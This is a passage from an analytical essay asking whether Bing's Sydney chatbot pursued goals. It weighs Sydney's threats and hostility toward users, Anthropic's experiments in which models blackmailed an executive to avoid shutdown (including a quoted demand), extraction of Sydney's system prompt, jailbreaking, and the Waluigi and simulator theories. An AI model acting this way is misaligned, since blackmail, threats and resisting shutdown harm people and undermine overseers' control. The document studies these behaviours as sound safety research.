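Even then, it would not be clear that Sydney had a goal in the sense that worries people. "Do not back down" could be a habit it followed without any purpose, or an aim it chose its words to achieve. To tell which, we have to look at what Sydney did when its words did not work.

### What pursuing a goal would look like

A chatbot that was pursuing a goal should take steps towards some end, find another way when something blocks it, and keep to the same end in different circumstances. Someone trying to catch a train, for example, walks towards the station, takes another street if one is closed, and still wants the train after stopping to answer the phone. A chatbot could pursue a goal in this sense without being conscious or doing it well.

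Researchers rarely say in advance what would count as evidence for or against an AI pursuing goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this complaint about research into AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. It compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers collected impressive anecdotes with no clear idea of what would count against their claims. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Much of the evidence about Sydney also consists of striking anecdotes, and many of the users were prompting it deliberately.

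The conditional threat to von Hagen is the most convincing example of Sydney acting towards a goal, because he might have left its rules alone if he had believed it. But Sydney was very bad at protecting those rules. Testers got it to print them within days, and one commenter on LessWrong reproduced the text many times. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability, the ability to do it, and Sydney could in principle have had the first without the second. But the goal would then have shown up mainly in threats, and hardly at all in withholding the rules, which was the one thing Sydney could actually do to protect them.

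There is less evidence that Sydney found ways around obstacles. When the safety filter removed its list of destructive acts, Roose, rather than Sydney, got around the filter by rephrasing his question. The quarrel about *Avatar* is a better example. When the user offered their phone as evidence, the chatbot made a new excuse, that the phone might have a virus. This looks like defending a position by any available means, but people also say such things in arguments of this kind, so it does little to show whether Sydney was pursuing a goal or imitating them. Sydney had few chances to provide stronger evidence, because it could only write when somebody wrote to it.

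Sydney's return to the subject of love after an exchange about a rake is the best-known case of persistence. But the whole conversation up to that point was still in the model's input, including several declarations of love, and a program that continues text will tend to pick up a theme that dominates it. Separate conversations are a stricter test because each began afresh, apart from what the chatbot could find on the web. Von Hagen's conversations apparently produced both a serious threat and a much milder reply. Sydney's apparent aims also varied widely between users. It defended its rules to one person, told another to leave his wife, and demanded that a third admit what year it was. Its temperament was more consistent. One commenter found the flavour of its hostility "really particular and consistent", and said that the same messages would not have produced anything similar from ChatGPT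 or Claude. But a chatbot, like a person, can be touchy in every conversation without having a plan.

The closest anyone in the thread came to an experiment was a test in which a user claimed that reading an actor's name would drive them to suicide. The test included a clever check on whether Bing understood the danger. If Bing gave the name before being provoked, the tester was to assume it had not understood and start again with different wording. In about five attempts, Bing never gave the name.

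If an angry Sydney tended to use the name half the time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of refusing five times in a row. If it tended to use the name one time in ten, the chance would have been 59%. So the result is some evidence that Sydney didn't readily try to hurt people who annoyed it, but almost no evidence that it didn't do so occasionally. The chatbot also ended most of the conversations, which left it fewer chances to use the name. A better test would also have included a comparison, such as the same conversation with a name the user had described as harmless.

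The February record is only weak evidence that Sydney was pursuing goals. The behaviour that looks most purposeful is also common in human arguments and love scenes, and users supplied many of the steps. The record does not rule goals out, because the people who could have run a proper experiment did not publish one.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

Two years later, Anthropic tried to observe such behaviour under controlled conditions. Its *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025) placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, described by Futurism, the model played Alex, an AI that controlled a company email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down later that day. Nobody told the model to threaten him. In a message quoted by VentureBeat, Claude listed the people who would receive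 details of the affair and ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The Decoder noted that these rates came from a text-only version of the test. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

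The blackmail in Anthropic's scenario looks much more like goal pursuit than anything Sydney did. The model had to find the affair among other emails, recognize that it could use the affair as leverage over the right person, and write a demand that would prevent the shutdown if he gave in. Sydney, by contrast, asked von Hagen to stop something he had largely finished doing. Anthropic could also run its scenario a hundred times and get nearly the same result.

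The results still do not show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, as Anthropic acknowledged. It wrote that it had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real situations usually offer better alternatives. A member of its alignment team later explained, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, that the purpose was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. An experimenter with that purpose will look for a scenario that produces blackmail. This is a reasonable way to show that blackmail can happen, but it is useless for estimating how often it will.

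Summerfield and colleagues went further and questioned whether the models were pursuing goals at all. In their view, researchers had asked a model to play a part, ruled out the harmless ways of succeeding, and then treated the obvious next step in the story as evidence of the model's character. By this argument, the blackmail was role-play in a better-written scenario than the one that produced Sydney's threats. Neither shows how a model behaves outside the role.

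In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested part of this question by examining whether a model's statements about its survival lead it to blackmail. They used four models that write out their reasoning before they act, and collected 20 examples from each in which the reasoning led to blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model continue from that point 100 times and checked how the outcome changed when the sentence's content was gone. Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference. Sentences in which the model planned its blackmail mattered more. They concluded that the talk of survival was more like a justification after the fact than a cause.

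This experiment supported Wentworth's warning against inferring a model's motives from its words. But it does not show that the models had no goal. The planning sentences did influence the outcome, and a motive can affect a decision without appearing in any sentence that a researcher could remove. The experiment suggests that people looking for goals in Sydney's transcripts focused on the least informative parts, the declarations of fear and longing, when they should have looked for plans.

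A more recent experiment counts against the simplest version of the role-play objection, that a model does harm only because a story calls for it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a series of choices between losing an assigned goal and doing something harmful. They presented the same choices in forms ranging from a bare question with a one-letter answer to a simulated mailbox. If the objection were right, adding a fictional setting should have made the model more willing to do harm, but it made the model more inclined to refuse. Having the model respond through a software tool raised the rate of harmful action.

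The model also became more willing to do harm as the goal became more important, and less willing as the harm became more severe. Together these two factors explained over half of the variation in the choices the researchers had set aside for testing. A system that weighs its goals against the harm of pursuing them would behave this way, but so would a model skillfully imitating such a system. The study also covered only one model, much less capable than the best ones of its time, so it leaves the larger dispute open.

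By May 2026, Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail had moved some way towards its critics' view. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues including Hubinger, still called the behaviour egregiously misaligned. But the company now thought the main cause was training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reported. The remedy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), was to teach the model the reasons for behaving well as well as the rules. If the models learned the behaviour from fiction, role-play becomes a more natural description of it, but they could still have had a goal, since a person can learn about blackmail from films and then use it to keep a job.

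## Was Sydney an early GPT-4 with too little training?

On 17 February 2023, the day Microsoft imposed the five-turn cap, gwern posted a long comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* about the differences between Sydney and ChatGPT. RLHF had made ChatGPT bland and obliging, whereas Sydney threatened people, so gwern suggested that Sydney had never been trained with RLHF. He thought it was a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues before connecting it to live web search. Two days later, Willison shared the comment in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and wrote that it fitted some of his own suspicions.

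### The argument from haste

Microsoft had called the new model more powerful than ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pointedly declined to say whether it was GPT-4. GPT-4 was also rumoured to be close to release. gwern therefore thought that Sydney was more likely than not some form of GPT-4.

He thought OpenAI and Microsoft were allies who shared as little as they could with each other. As far as he knew, Microsoft had received the source code when it licensed GPT-3, but no checkpoints or training data. He guessed that for Sydney it had received a checkpoint and little else, and that OpenAI had kept the data behind ChatGPT's RLHF, which had taken years of user feedback and a lot of paid labour to produce.

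Microsoft would then have had to build its own RLHF, and the new Bing launched only ten weeks after ChatGPT. RLHF involves training a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjusting the chatbot until that model scores its replies highly. The adjustment is unstable and has many settings to get wrong. OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on such methods for more than six years. Supervised fine-tuning needs only example dialogues and training code that Microsoft already had, so gwern thought an engineer with two months to ship would be crazy to attempt anything else.

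His hypothesis also accounted for the name "Sydney" and the chatbot's emoji. Microsoft's executives had blamed the name's survival on hasty early training. gwern took this to mean that the name ran through the example dialogues, which would explain why Microsoft could not get rid of it by editing the system prompt. He suspected that some of the dialogues came from the company's older chatbots, such as Xiaoice, which young people in China used for small talk. A model that imitated such chats might well bicker, flirt and overuse emoji, but nobody outside Microsoft had seen the dialogues.

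The ten-week timeline is a shaky part of the argument. Nadella recalled seeing Prometheus, Microsoft's name for the system behind Bing Chat, in the summer of 2022. gwern conceded that the company might have had closer to six months, although he thought the rush began only with ChatGPT's success. Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. In it, a user in India complained about a rude new Bing chat mode that had written, "I am perfect and superior." If this was the same model, neither a rush to answer ChatGPT nor press coverage of Sydney can have caused the rudeness, because both came later, though the rush may explain why Microsoft launched without fixing it.

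Another gap in the argument is that OpenAI could have carried out RLHF on the checkpoint before handing it to Microsoft, in which case Microsoft's deadline would hardly matter. gwern thought that fine-tuning on dialogues afterwards would have undone most of the RLHF, because the model would have gone back to imitating text. He admitted that he knew of no case where anyone had tried this.

### What Sydney's writing suggested

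Haste explains only why Microsoft might have skipped RLHF. Gwern's evidence that it did was Sydney's recurring behavior, which reminded him of a base model.

Sydney repeated itself. Base models easily get caught in loops because each repetition makes another more likely. Human raters hate this and mark it down, and gwern had never seen ChatGPT do it. Another commenter described Sydney repeating the same opening over and over with a small variation.

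Sydney's poetry was also less uniform than ChatGPT's. Both defaulted to rhyming couplets and quatrains, but Sydney varied them more and would attempt unrhymed verse, which ChatGPT generally refused to write. RLHF might well produce ChatGPT's narrowness, since rewarding a model for the style raters like makes it less likely to write in others.

Sydney's replies also grew wilder as a chat went on, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd reply.

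gwern had not used Bing when he wrote all this. The waiting list was long, and he assumed that Microsoft would have removed the interesting behaviour before he got in, so he was working from other people's screenshots, which can show that Sydney repeated itself but not how often.

Repetition is also weaker evidence about RLHF than he suggested. One commenter, who agreed that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, noted that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA did not repeat themselves in the same way, although neither had been trained with RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning on good data was evidently enough to prevent it. Sydney's repetition therefore suggests poor or insufficient fine-tuning, which could have happened with or without RLHF. Another commenter blamed the system prompt, whose long list of similar rules might have encouraged the model to write in the same way. The poetry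 is harder to explain, because neither clumsy training dialogues nor a repetitive prompt would obviously make a chatbot more likely to write without rhyme. But gwern did not count how often Sydney's poems were unrhymed, and free verse is weak evidence about Microsoft's engineering.

### Why imitation can go off course

gwern thought the drift in long chats was an instance of a known weakness of imitation, which he called "the DAgger problem", after an algorithm designed to solve it. The algorithm comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One of their test cases was a program that learned to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player. A good player rarely lets the car slide towards the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. The program makes a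 small steering error, finds itself nearer the edge than the player usually was, and has less to copy. Its next error is likely to be bigger.

A chatbot can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its example dialogues show an assistant being polite to reasonable people, but it writes one slightly testy reply and the user objects. The text it has to continue now looks less like those dialogues and more like the start of a quarrel on a web forum, and a base model was trained on many such quarrels. A testier reply becomes more probable, and the user's answer to that reply makes further hostility more probable still.

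Ross and Bagnell had earlier bounded how much an imitator's errors can add up. Let T be the number of steps and ε the imitator's average error rate in the situations that the expert's own behaviour leads to. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by no more than T²ε. T is squared because the first error can happen at any of T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain, of which there are up to T. Ross and colleagues noted that the bound is tight, meaning that the penalty does grow this fast on some problems.

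Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the program act for itself. The expert then labels each situation the program reached with the right action, and the program trains on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the excess cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures the best achievable error rate in the situations that the program itself creates, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows in proportion to T. If a single error is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the excess cost can again grow with the square of T.

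An invented example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a chatbot that is behaving normally has a 1% chance of derailing at each turn. The table compares a chatbot that never recovers with one that is back to normal by the next turn.

| Length of chat | Chance of no derailment | Expected bad turns, no recovery | Expected bad turns, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 97% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
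| 5 turns | 95% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 15 turns | 86% | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 50 turns | 61% | 10.9 | 0.5 |

Both chatbots go wrong at some point in about 39% of 50-turn chats. Any chatbot with a constant failure rate would have more trouble in long conversations, so the fact that Sydney did is weak evidence of compounding error. When a chat grows from 5 turns to 50, the number of bad turns rises tenfold for the chatbot that recovers and more than seventyfold for the one that doesn't. gwern's observation that ChatGPT recovered and Sydney did not is therefore the more important evidence, and the *Avatar* quarrel fits it well. Roose's conversation fits less well, because Sydney gave him sensible advice about a rake before it went back to talking about love.

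RLHF gives a model some of the benefit that DAgger gives the racing program, because people rate replies the model itself wrote. Unlike DAgger, though, RLHF scores each reply without supplying a better one. And if the raters see only short chats, training may still include nothing like the fortieth turn of an argument.

Since gwern wrote, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) have shown in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can do much better than the old bound suggests. They assumed the same weights at every step and the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to what the expert actually did. Language models are normally trained this way. If the expert always responds to the same situation with the same action, the imitator's shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the length, and DAgger-style correction cannot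 improve on that without further assumptions. If the expert's choices are partly random, as a person's choice of words surely is, the shortfall can still grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In their small tests on language generation, the imitator's performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than the theory.

The square describes a worst case, not a forecast for Bing. The theory also assumes that the world responds to the imitator by the same rules as it did to the expert, but Microsoft's sample dialogues presumably did not feature the hundreds of people who tried to break the product in February 2023. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, warns more simply that imitation is likely to do badly on prompts unlike its training examples. That fits von Hagen's case better than compounding error does.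 If Sydney threatened him in its first reply, it had made no earlier errors to compound, but the search results about his leak had already put it in an unusual situation.

Drift may also have had a more mundane cause. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft manager who worked on Bing, said that in long chats the model stopped distinguishing its own messages from the user's and began to continue the user's side of the argument.

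### Hubinger's other explanations

In reply to a commenter, Hubinger gave several explanations besides the scary one. One was that Microsoft had barely tried RLHF, or had not tried it at all, which summarizes gwern's hypothesis. Most of the others allow that RLHF took place.

Microsoft might have used different raters from OpenAI's or given them very different instructions. Raters told to reward a lively personality might have produced a livelier chatbot than anyone wanted. They seem less likely to have approved of replies telling customers they had not been good users, though such replies may never have come up during rating. The commenter had similarly suggested that RLHF had taught Sydney a different character and that somebody had chosen its traits badly.

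Sydney's character may also have been a matter of chance. Hubinger thought the result of RLHF might depend heavily on the path training happens to take, so two runs with similar data could produce very different characters. This is almost impossible for outsiders to test, because it would require a second training run.

He also wondered whether the model was distilled, that is, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one so that each answer costs less to produce. This is compatible with the account of gwern, who later speculated that Prometheus might be one of the smaller members of a GPT-4 family, since Microsoft had to pay for every reply.

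Hubinger's last suggestion, nearly the opposite of gwern's, was that Sydney had too much RLHF, or the wrong sort. Sydney's personality reminded him of over-optimised models. The second model in RLHF only approximates what people like. If developers push the chatbot too hard towards high scores, it begins to exploit the errors in that approximation, producing replies that score well but read strangely.

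The same screenshots therefore suggested too little RLHF to one experienced reader and too much to another. The poetry slightly favours gwern's explanation, because hard optimisation would probably narrow a chatbot's style, and Sydney's was broader than ChatGPT's. Otherwise the transcripts give little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Hubinger acknowledged that it was difficult to tell without knowing more about the training.

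### Was it GPT-4 at all?

Several commenters doubted that Sydney was an early GPT-4. One noted that, according to the leaked system prompt, the model's knowledge ended in 2021, the same year as that of the model behind ChatGPT. He would have expected GPT-4's to end in 2022. gwern distrusted the leaks because the longer ones described commands for deleting or updating what the model knew about a topic. No such model could have carried out those commands, so Sydney had made up at least part of the text. He also did not find a 2021 date strange. If Nadella had seen the model in the summer of 2022, OpenAI must have assembled the training data well before then, and web search could supply more recent information.

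Someone disappointed by Bing raised a second doubt, saying that it failed simple logic and math questions, just as ChatGPT did, and that searching the web was not much of an advance. gwern replied with a riddle that Sydney had solved. The riddle was written in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. It asked for three celebrities whose first names begin with the x-th letter of the alphabet, where x is the square root of 7, rounded down, plus 1. The root is about 2.65, so x is 3 and the letter is C. Sydney answered Catherine Zeta-Jones, Chris Pratt and Ciara. gwern argued that search could not have helped, because the only facts it might have supplied were the names of very famous people.

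Another commenter then gave ChatGPT the same riddle. It sometimes got everything right but often made mistakes in the decoding, and in one attempt it correctly worked out the letter C but then started naming three "celeries". This suggests that Sydney was somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT, but the comparison rests on one question, which somebody had posted because Sydney's answer was impressive. gwern became less sure for a while that Sydney was GPT-4, because an anonymous source told him it was not. He suggested assuming that it was perhaps a GPT-3 with a lot of extra training. He thought the difference mattered little, except that a GPT-4 was less likely to be a copy of ChatGPT with the RLHF included.

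Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, and gwern added a note to his comment declaring that he had been right. He was right about the model, but his explanation of Sydney's behaviour depended on how it was trained, which can't be inferred from the model's name.

### Does RLHF make a chatbot sturdier?

gwern assumed throughout that a chatbot with RLHF is harder to knock off course than one with only supervised fine-tuning. A commenter asked whether there was any evidence for this, and suggested comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, OpenAI's later model with RLHF. gwern believed that some of the RLHF papers had shown such an advantage, but he had no reference to hand. He predicted that the older model would prove much easier to hack. He also pointed out that nobody had seriously tried, whereas whole online communities were devoted to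 breaking ChatGPT.

Researchers have since compared the two kinds of training more carefully, mostly on reasoning problems. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. After supervised fine-tuning, the model did well on problems like its training examples and badly on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning produced much better results on unfamiliar problems, but it worked properly only after some supervised fine-tuning had steadied the format of the model's answers. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) lists other results that favor reinforcement learning, including a gain of 8 points over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar medical questions.

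These results popularized the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning), but other researchers soon qualified it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the evidence for the slogan came from widely varying conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues did not train the supervised model on long worked solutions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems if the training data are suitable.

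None of this tests what gwern had in mind. A card game has a right answer, so training can reward correctness directly, while RLHF relies on people's opinions. The game also doesn't test how the model responds to insults. Still, the later work gives his assumption some support, and it gives at least as much to the commenter who blamed the quality of Microsoft's data. A company with excellent dialogues might have produced a civil chatbot with supervised fine-tuning alone, particularly if some dialogues had shown an assistant making a mistake and then calming the angry user.

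### What followed for RLHF

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, was appalled at what he called Microsoft's "arrogant, dangerous incompetence". But he saw some good news in gwern's theory, because if Microsoft had left out RLHF, Sydney would not be evidence that OpenAI's version of RLHF stops working as models get larger.

gwern agreed and took little comfort from it, because people's success in jailbreaking ChatGPT had already shown that RLHF had problems. He compared the situation to a well-known article from 27 years earlier on how attackers can exploit errors in the way programs written in C handle memory. Many programmers had answered by patching each example and carrying on with C, and decades later attackers were still finding new holes of the same kind. He feared that AI developers would treat jailbreaks likewise, as a series of small bugs. Cannell's point and gwern's are consistent.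 One is that Sydney did not show RLHF failing, and the other is that ChatGPT did.

A separate argument, about the commercial effects of RLHF, had begun before Sydney became news. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on the method against the charge that it mainly helped companies sell AI. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well. One commenter was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success, which he credited mostly to RLHF. If he was right, researchers who had developed RLHF for safety had also helped start a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter thought it was more like eight to sixteen.

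Christiano had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He attributed ChatGPT's success to other things, such as its training as a conversational assistant, its ease of use, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. He thought that supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

After Sydney appeared, the critic returned to the thread with what he took to be new data. He argued that if gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best technique after RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. gwern added that scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a product will fare once people try to abuse it, and that Christiano had left web search out of his comparison, even though users were deliberately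 exploiting it.

Sydney is poor evidence on this question because it differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, system prompt, training dialogues and web access, and perhaps also in RLHF. Web search confuses the critic's comparison at least as much as Christiano's. Christiano's claim was also specifically about *good* dialogues, and the commenter who had noticed that text-davinci-002 did not repeat itself thought Microsoft had got far worse results than supervised fine-tuning could have achieved. The critic conceded that data quality might explain the whole difference, though he doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be much more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

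That condition was probably never met. On 1 March Parakhin mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes in a Bing update, which agrees with the critic's prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF but does not show that Microsoft had no alternative. "Unviable" also looks too strong for a product that the company kept open throughout and whose limits it began to relax within four days. The episode makes it plausible that RLHF was the quickest way to make a chatbot that a large company could safely release under its own name, which is a narrower claim than either man made.

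### Undertrained or misaligned?

In the broad sense of "misaligned", gwern's hypothesis is consistent with Hubinger's title, though some readers took it as a rebuttal because it suggested that Sydney was merely unfinished. Too little training would explain why Sydney behaved in ways its developers did not want. It would also add detail to Hubinger's own complaint that Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the chatbot badly.

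The hypothesis that Sydney had too little training competes with the scary one, that agentic failures are harder to remove from larger models. If Microsoft never applied the usual methods for removing these failures, Sydney's behavior is not evidence of how hard they are to remove. Sydney would support the scary hypothesis only if somebody showed that it had threatened people even after RLHF comparable to ChatGPT's.

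Even if Sydney was undertrained, that would not settle whether it had misaligned goals. A model without RLHF could have no goals, or it could have goals that RLHF would have suppressed. gwern did not think that his explanation made Sydney harmless. He expected a GPT-4 to show the self-preservation that Perez and colleagues had found, and more of it than any earlier model. RLHF had not reduced self-preservation in their study, but raters might still have penalized Sydney's viciousness, regardless of how the model continued to answer questionnaires about shutdown.

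OpenAI could have tested much of this by giving the same checkpoint proper RLHF and then repeating the February conversations. If the threats had disappeared even in kinds of conversation the raters had never seen, too little training would have explained the problem almost completely. If they had disappeared only in the kinds the raters had seen, the training would have hidden the problem without fixing it.

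Too little training could explain why nothing restrained Sydney's hostility, but not why Sydney had such a consistent personality. A base model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, and most of the people whose writing it learned from do not threaten strangers during an argument about the date. Light training on chat transcripts might leave all those voices available, yet users in different countries kept encountering much the same touchy, needy character who was fond of emoji.

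## Was Sydney a character the model was playing?

To predict the next line of a novel, forum post or interview, a language model has to estimate what a particular character or person would say. Training on text therefore makes a model good at imitating people, and many of those who discussed Bing thought Sydney was a persona produced in this way, a consistent character with its own tone and apparent attitudes. On this view, Sydney was touchy and needy because the model kept playing that character, and explaining the behavior would not require a hidden plan.

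### Simulators and characters

The best-known statement of this view, *Simulators* (2022) by the pseudonymous researcher janus, predates Sydney. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a woman walking to the station, though only the woman is trying to get anywhere. janus called the network a "simulator", a rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text "simulacra". A character can have goals and make plans, but the network would just as easily write a character with the opposite goals, or make the plan fail because stories about ambitious villains often end that way.

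janus named the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. The essay's example is a prompt about a desperate smuggler who has to carry radioactive material across several African borders. The model works out how to contact the client, whom to bribe and how to get a visa, although nobody had written that plan down for it to copy. So a simulated smuggler really can plan, but the network has no stake in whether the shipment arrives, and if the user changes the scene the smuggler disappears.

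janus was writing about models trained only to predict text. RLHF might change the picture, because it rewards a model for pleasing raters and not for predicting accurately. If gwern was right that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, Sydney was closer than ChatGPT to the kind of system in the essay.

### An insecure character

janus took up the sameness of Sydney's outbursts under Hubinger's post, after another commenter complained that most such failures were "cheesy" because a person had worked hard to produce them. janus replied that Bing often behaved this way when nobody was coaxing it. It had an "attractor" for defensive behaviour, meaning a state that conversations tended to fall into from many different starting points. Users could set it off, but it was "being poked rather than programmed". To get malice from ChatGPT or Claude, they generally had to ask for an evil character or trick the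 model into playing one.

One of janus's examples of poking was calling the chatbot "kiddo". The person who had done so then replied in the thread that they had meant the word kindly, and that "it still got cranky".

Richard Korzekwa agreed that Bing's chatbot was misaligned from the point of view of its users and developers, but he did not find it obviously worse than a "normal-ish, but insecure human". He had used Bing for about a week, mainly for searches and friendly conversation, and had seen only one clear case of it getting defensive. In most of the screenshots, he thought, many humans would have become defensive too, because users were talking to the chatbot the way people talk to someone they want to upset.

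These two accounts can largely be reconciled, since Korzekwa's explains when Sydney turned hostile and janus's explains the form the hostility took. Provocation can't be the whole explanation, because provoking ChatGPT had not produced anyone like Sydney. An insecure human is also a character, one that ChatGPT could presumably have played but by default did not. The accounts do disagree about how much provocation it took to make Sydney hostile. A week of ordinary use is better evidence about that than a collection of screenshots, but it was only one person's week, and Sydney had turned hostile toward another user after an innocent question about ASCII art.

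### Acting out a story

Karnofsky guessed, more specifically, that Bing was acting out a familiar kind of story. He thought so because he expected an AI to develop goals of its own mainly through ambitious trial-and-error training, and as far as he understood, Bing Chat had not had much of that. He had no access to the chatbot and said he was relying on tweets and articles.

Some of the record supports the view that Sydney was a character the model was playing. In November 2022, a user in India reported telling Sydney that a rival AI called Sofia was better, and later threatening to complain to Sydney's creator. Sydney answered that it was busy with a "secret and urgent mission" to expose her and save the world, and that she was a "human enemy". The user had not asked for a story. The LessWrong page *waluigi effect* describes purported screenshots from February 2023 in which a user did ask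 Sydney for a story about itself. It wrote about a Sydney bound by rules, as it was in reality, that "wanted to be free" and break them all. Roose got much the same theme by asking about a shadow self.

The *Avatar* quarrel fits his explanation less well. Few stories about rogue AIs involve a dispute over a cinema listing, and the conversation more closely resembles an argument between strangers on a forum. If "a kind of story" includes forum arguments, nothing Sydney wrote could count against the explanation, since all of it resembled something that somebody had written. To make the guess testable, he would have to specify which conversation openings lead to which stories.

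Karnofsky added that acting out a story "could be dangerous too". He expected Bing to become less weird over time, in a way that might comfort people more than it should.

### The hidden character description

The character may have come from the system prompt. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted a version of the prompt on 8 February 2023, a day before von Hagen did. Many system prompts address the model as "you", but most of this one described Sydney in the third person. It described Sydney as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search, which identified as "Bing Search" and did not disclose the alias "Sydney". A program that continues text could process this much like an author's notes on a character with a secret name.

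gwern and janus disagreed about whether the leaked text was reliable. gwern had noticed the impossible commands in the longer leaks and at first called those leaks fake. janus did not believe this "for a second", having extracted the same text many times without the chatbot searching the web. janus also argued that the chatbot had not merely memorised the text during fine-tuning, because the text had changed when Microsoft updated Bing a few days earlier.

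gwern then retreated to saying that the leaks were neither wholly real nor complete. A Microsoft manager had indicated that they left out sample conversations included in the prompt. janus went looking and recovered one, between the chatbot and a "Human A". The chatbot's attempts to print it kept breaking off, apparently because the sample contained markers that end a message, so janus had it write the text in base64. janus also proposed a way to separate real text from invention, which was to ask for the prompt in many different ways and see which parts stayed the same.

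Microsoft had already confirmed the main point on 14 February, when its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Liu's method worked and that the rules he had obtained were genuine. Her confirmation did not cover every longer version that circulated afterwards, so gwern was right to be wary of details that appeared in only some of them.

The prompt clearly affected how Sydney talked. One commenter noticed that when Sydney refused to reveal its instructions, it called them "confidential and permanent", even though permanence had nothing to do with the question. Another commenter traced the phrase to the rules in the prompt. The prompt also gave the character something to be defensive about. But the rules Liu published contained no instruction to be rude or lovesick, so they can explain that behavior only if the model inferred it from them.

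Search results about Bing Chat could add to this description during a conversation. On 13 February a Reddit user described the chatbot's hostile reaction to an Ars Technica article about its vulnerability to prompt injection, and Ars Technica then reproduced the behaviour. A person might also bristle at an unflattering article, but for a language model the article can also be a cue for how to play a character. Press coverage at most made the character easier to elicit, since the Indian exchange came before any of it.

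### The Waluigi argument

Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect*, published on LessWrong in early March 2023, tried to explain how a model could infer a bad temper from good instructions. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games. Nardo claimed that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property.

The argument starts from the idea that a model infers from a dialogue who might be speaking. In Nardo's example, a developer wants a chatbot that hates croissants and writes a dialogue in which it says so. The text fits both a character who sincerely hates croissants and one who secretly loves them but pretends to hate them. The model's prediction of the next words is a mixture of what each character would say, weighted by how probable that character is given the text so far.

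Nardo offered several reasons to think that the secret rebel gets a substantial weight. Rules tend to appear in texts near accounts of people breaking them, so a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them. Stories also pair heroes with villains who invert their traits, as *101 Dalmatians* pairs its dog-loving couple with Cruella de Vil.

The remaining reason is based on information theory. If a model would produce a certain character one time in a million, picking out that character takes about 20 bits of information, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. Fine-tuning has to supply those bits. Once it has specified a polite, honest and loyal character, specifying the opposite takes only the few extra bits needed to reverse those traits.

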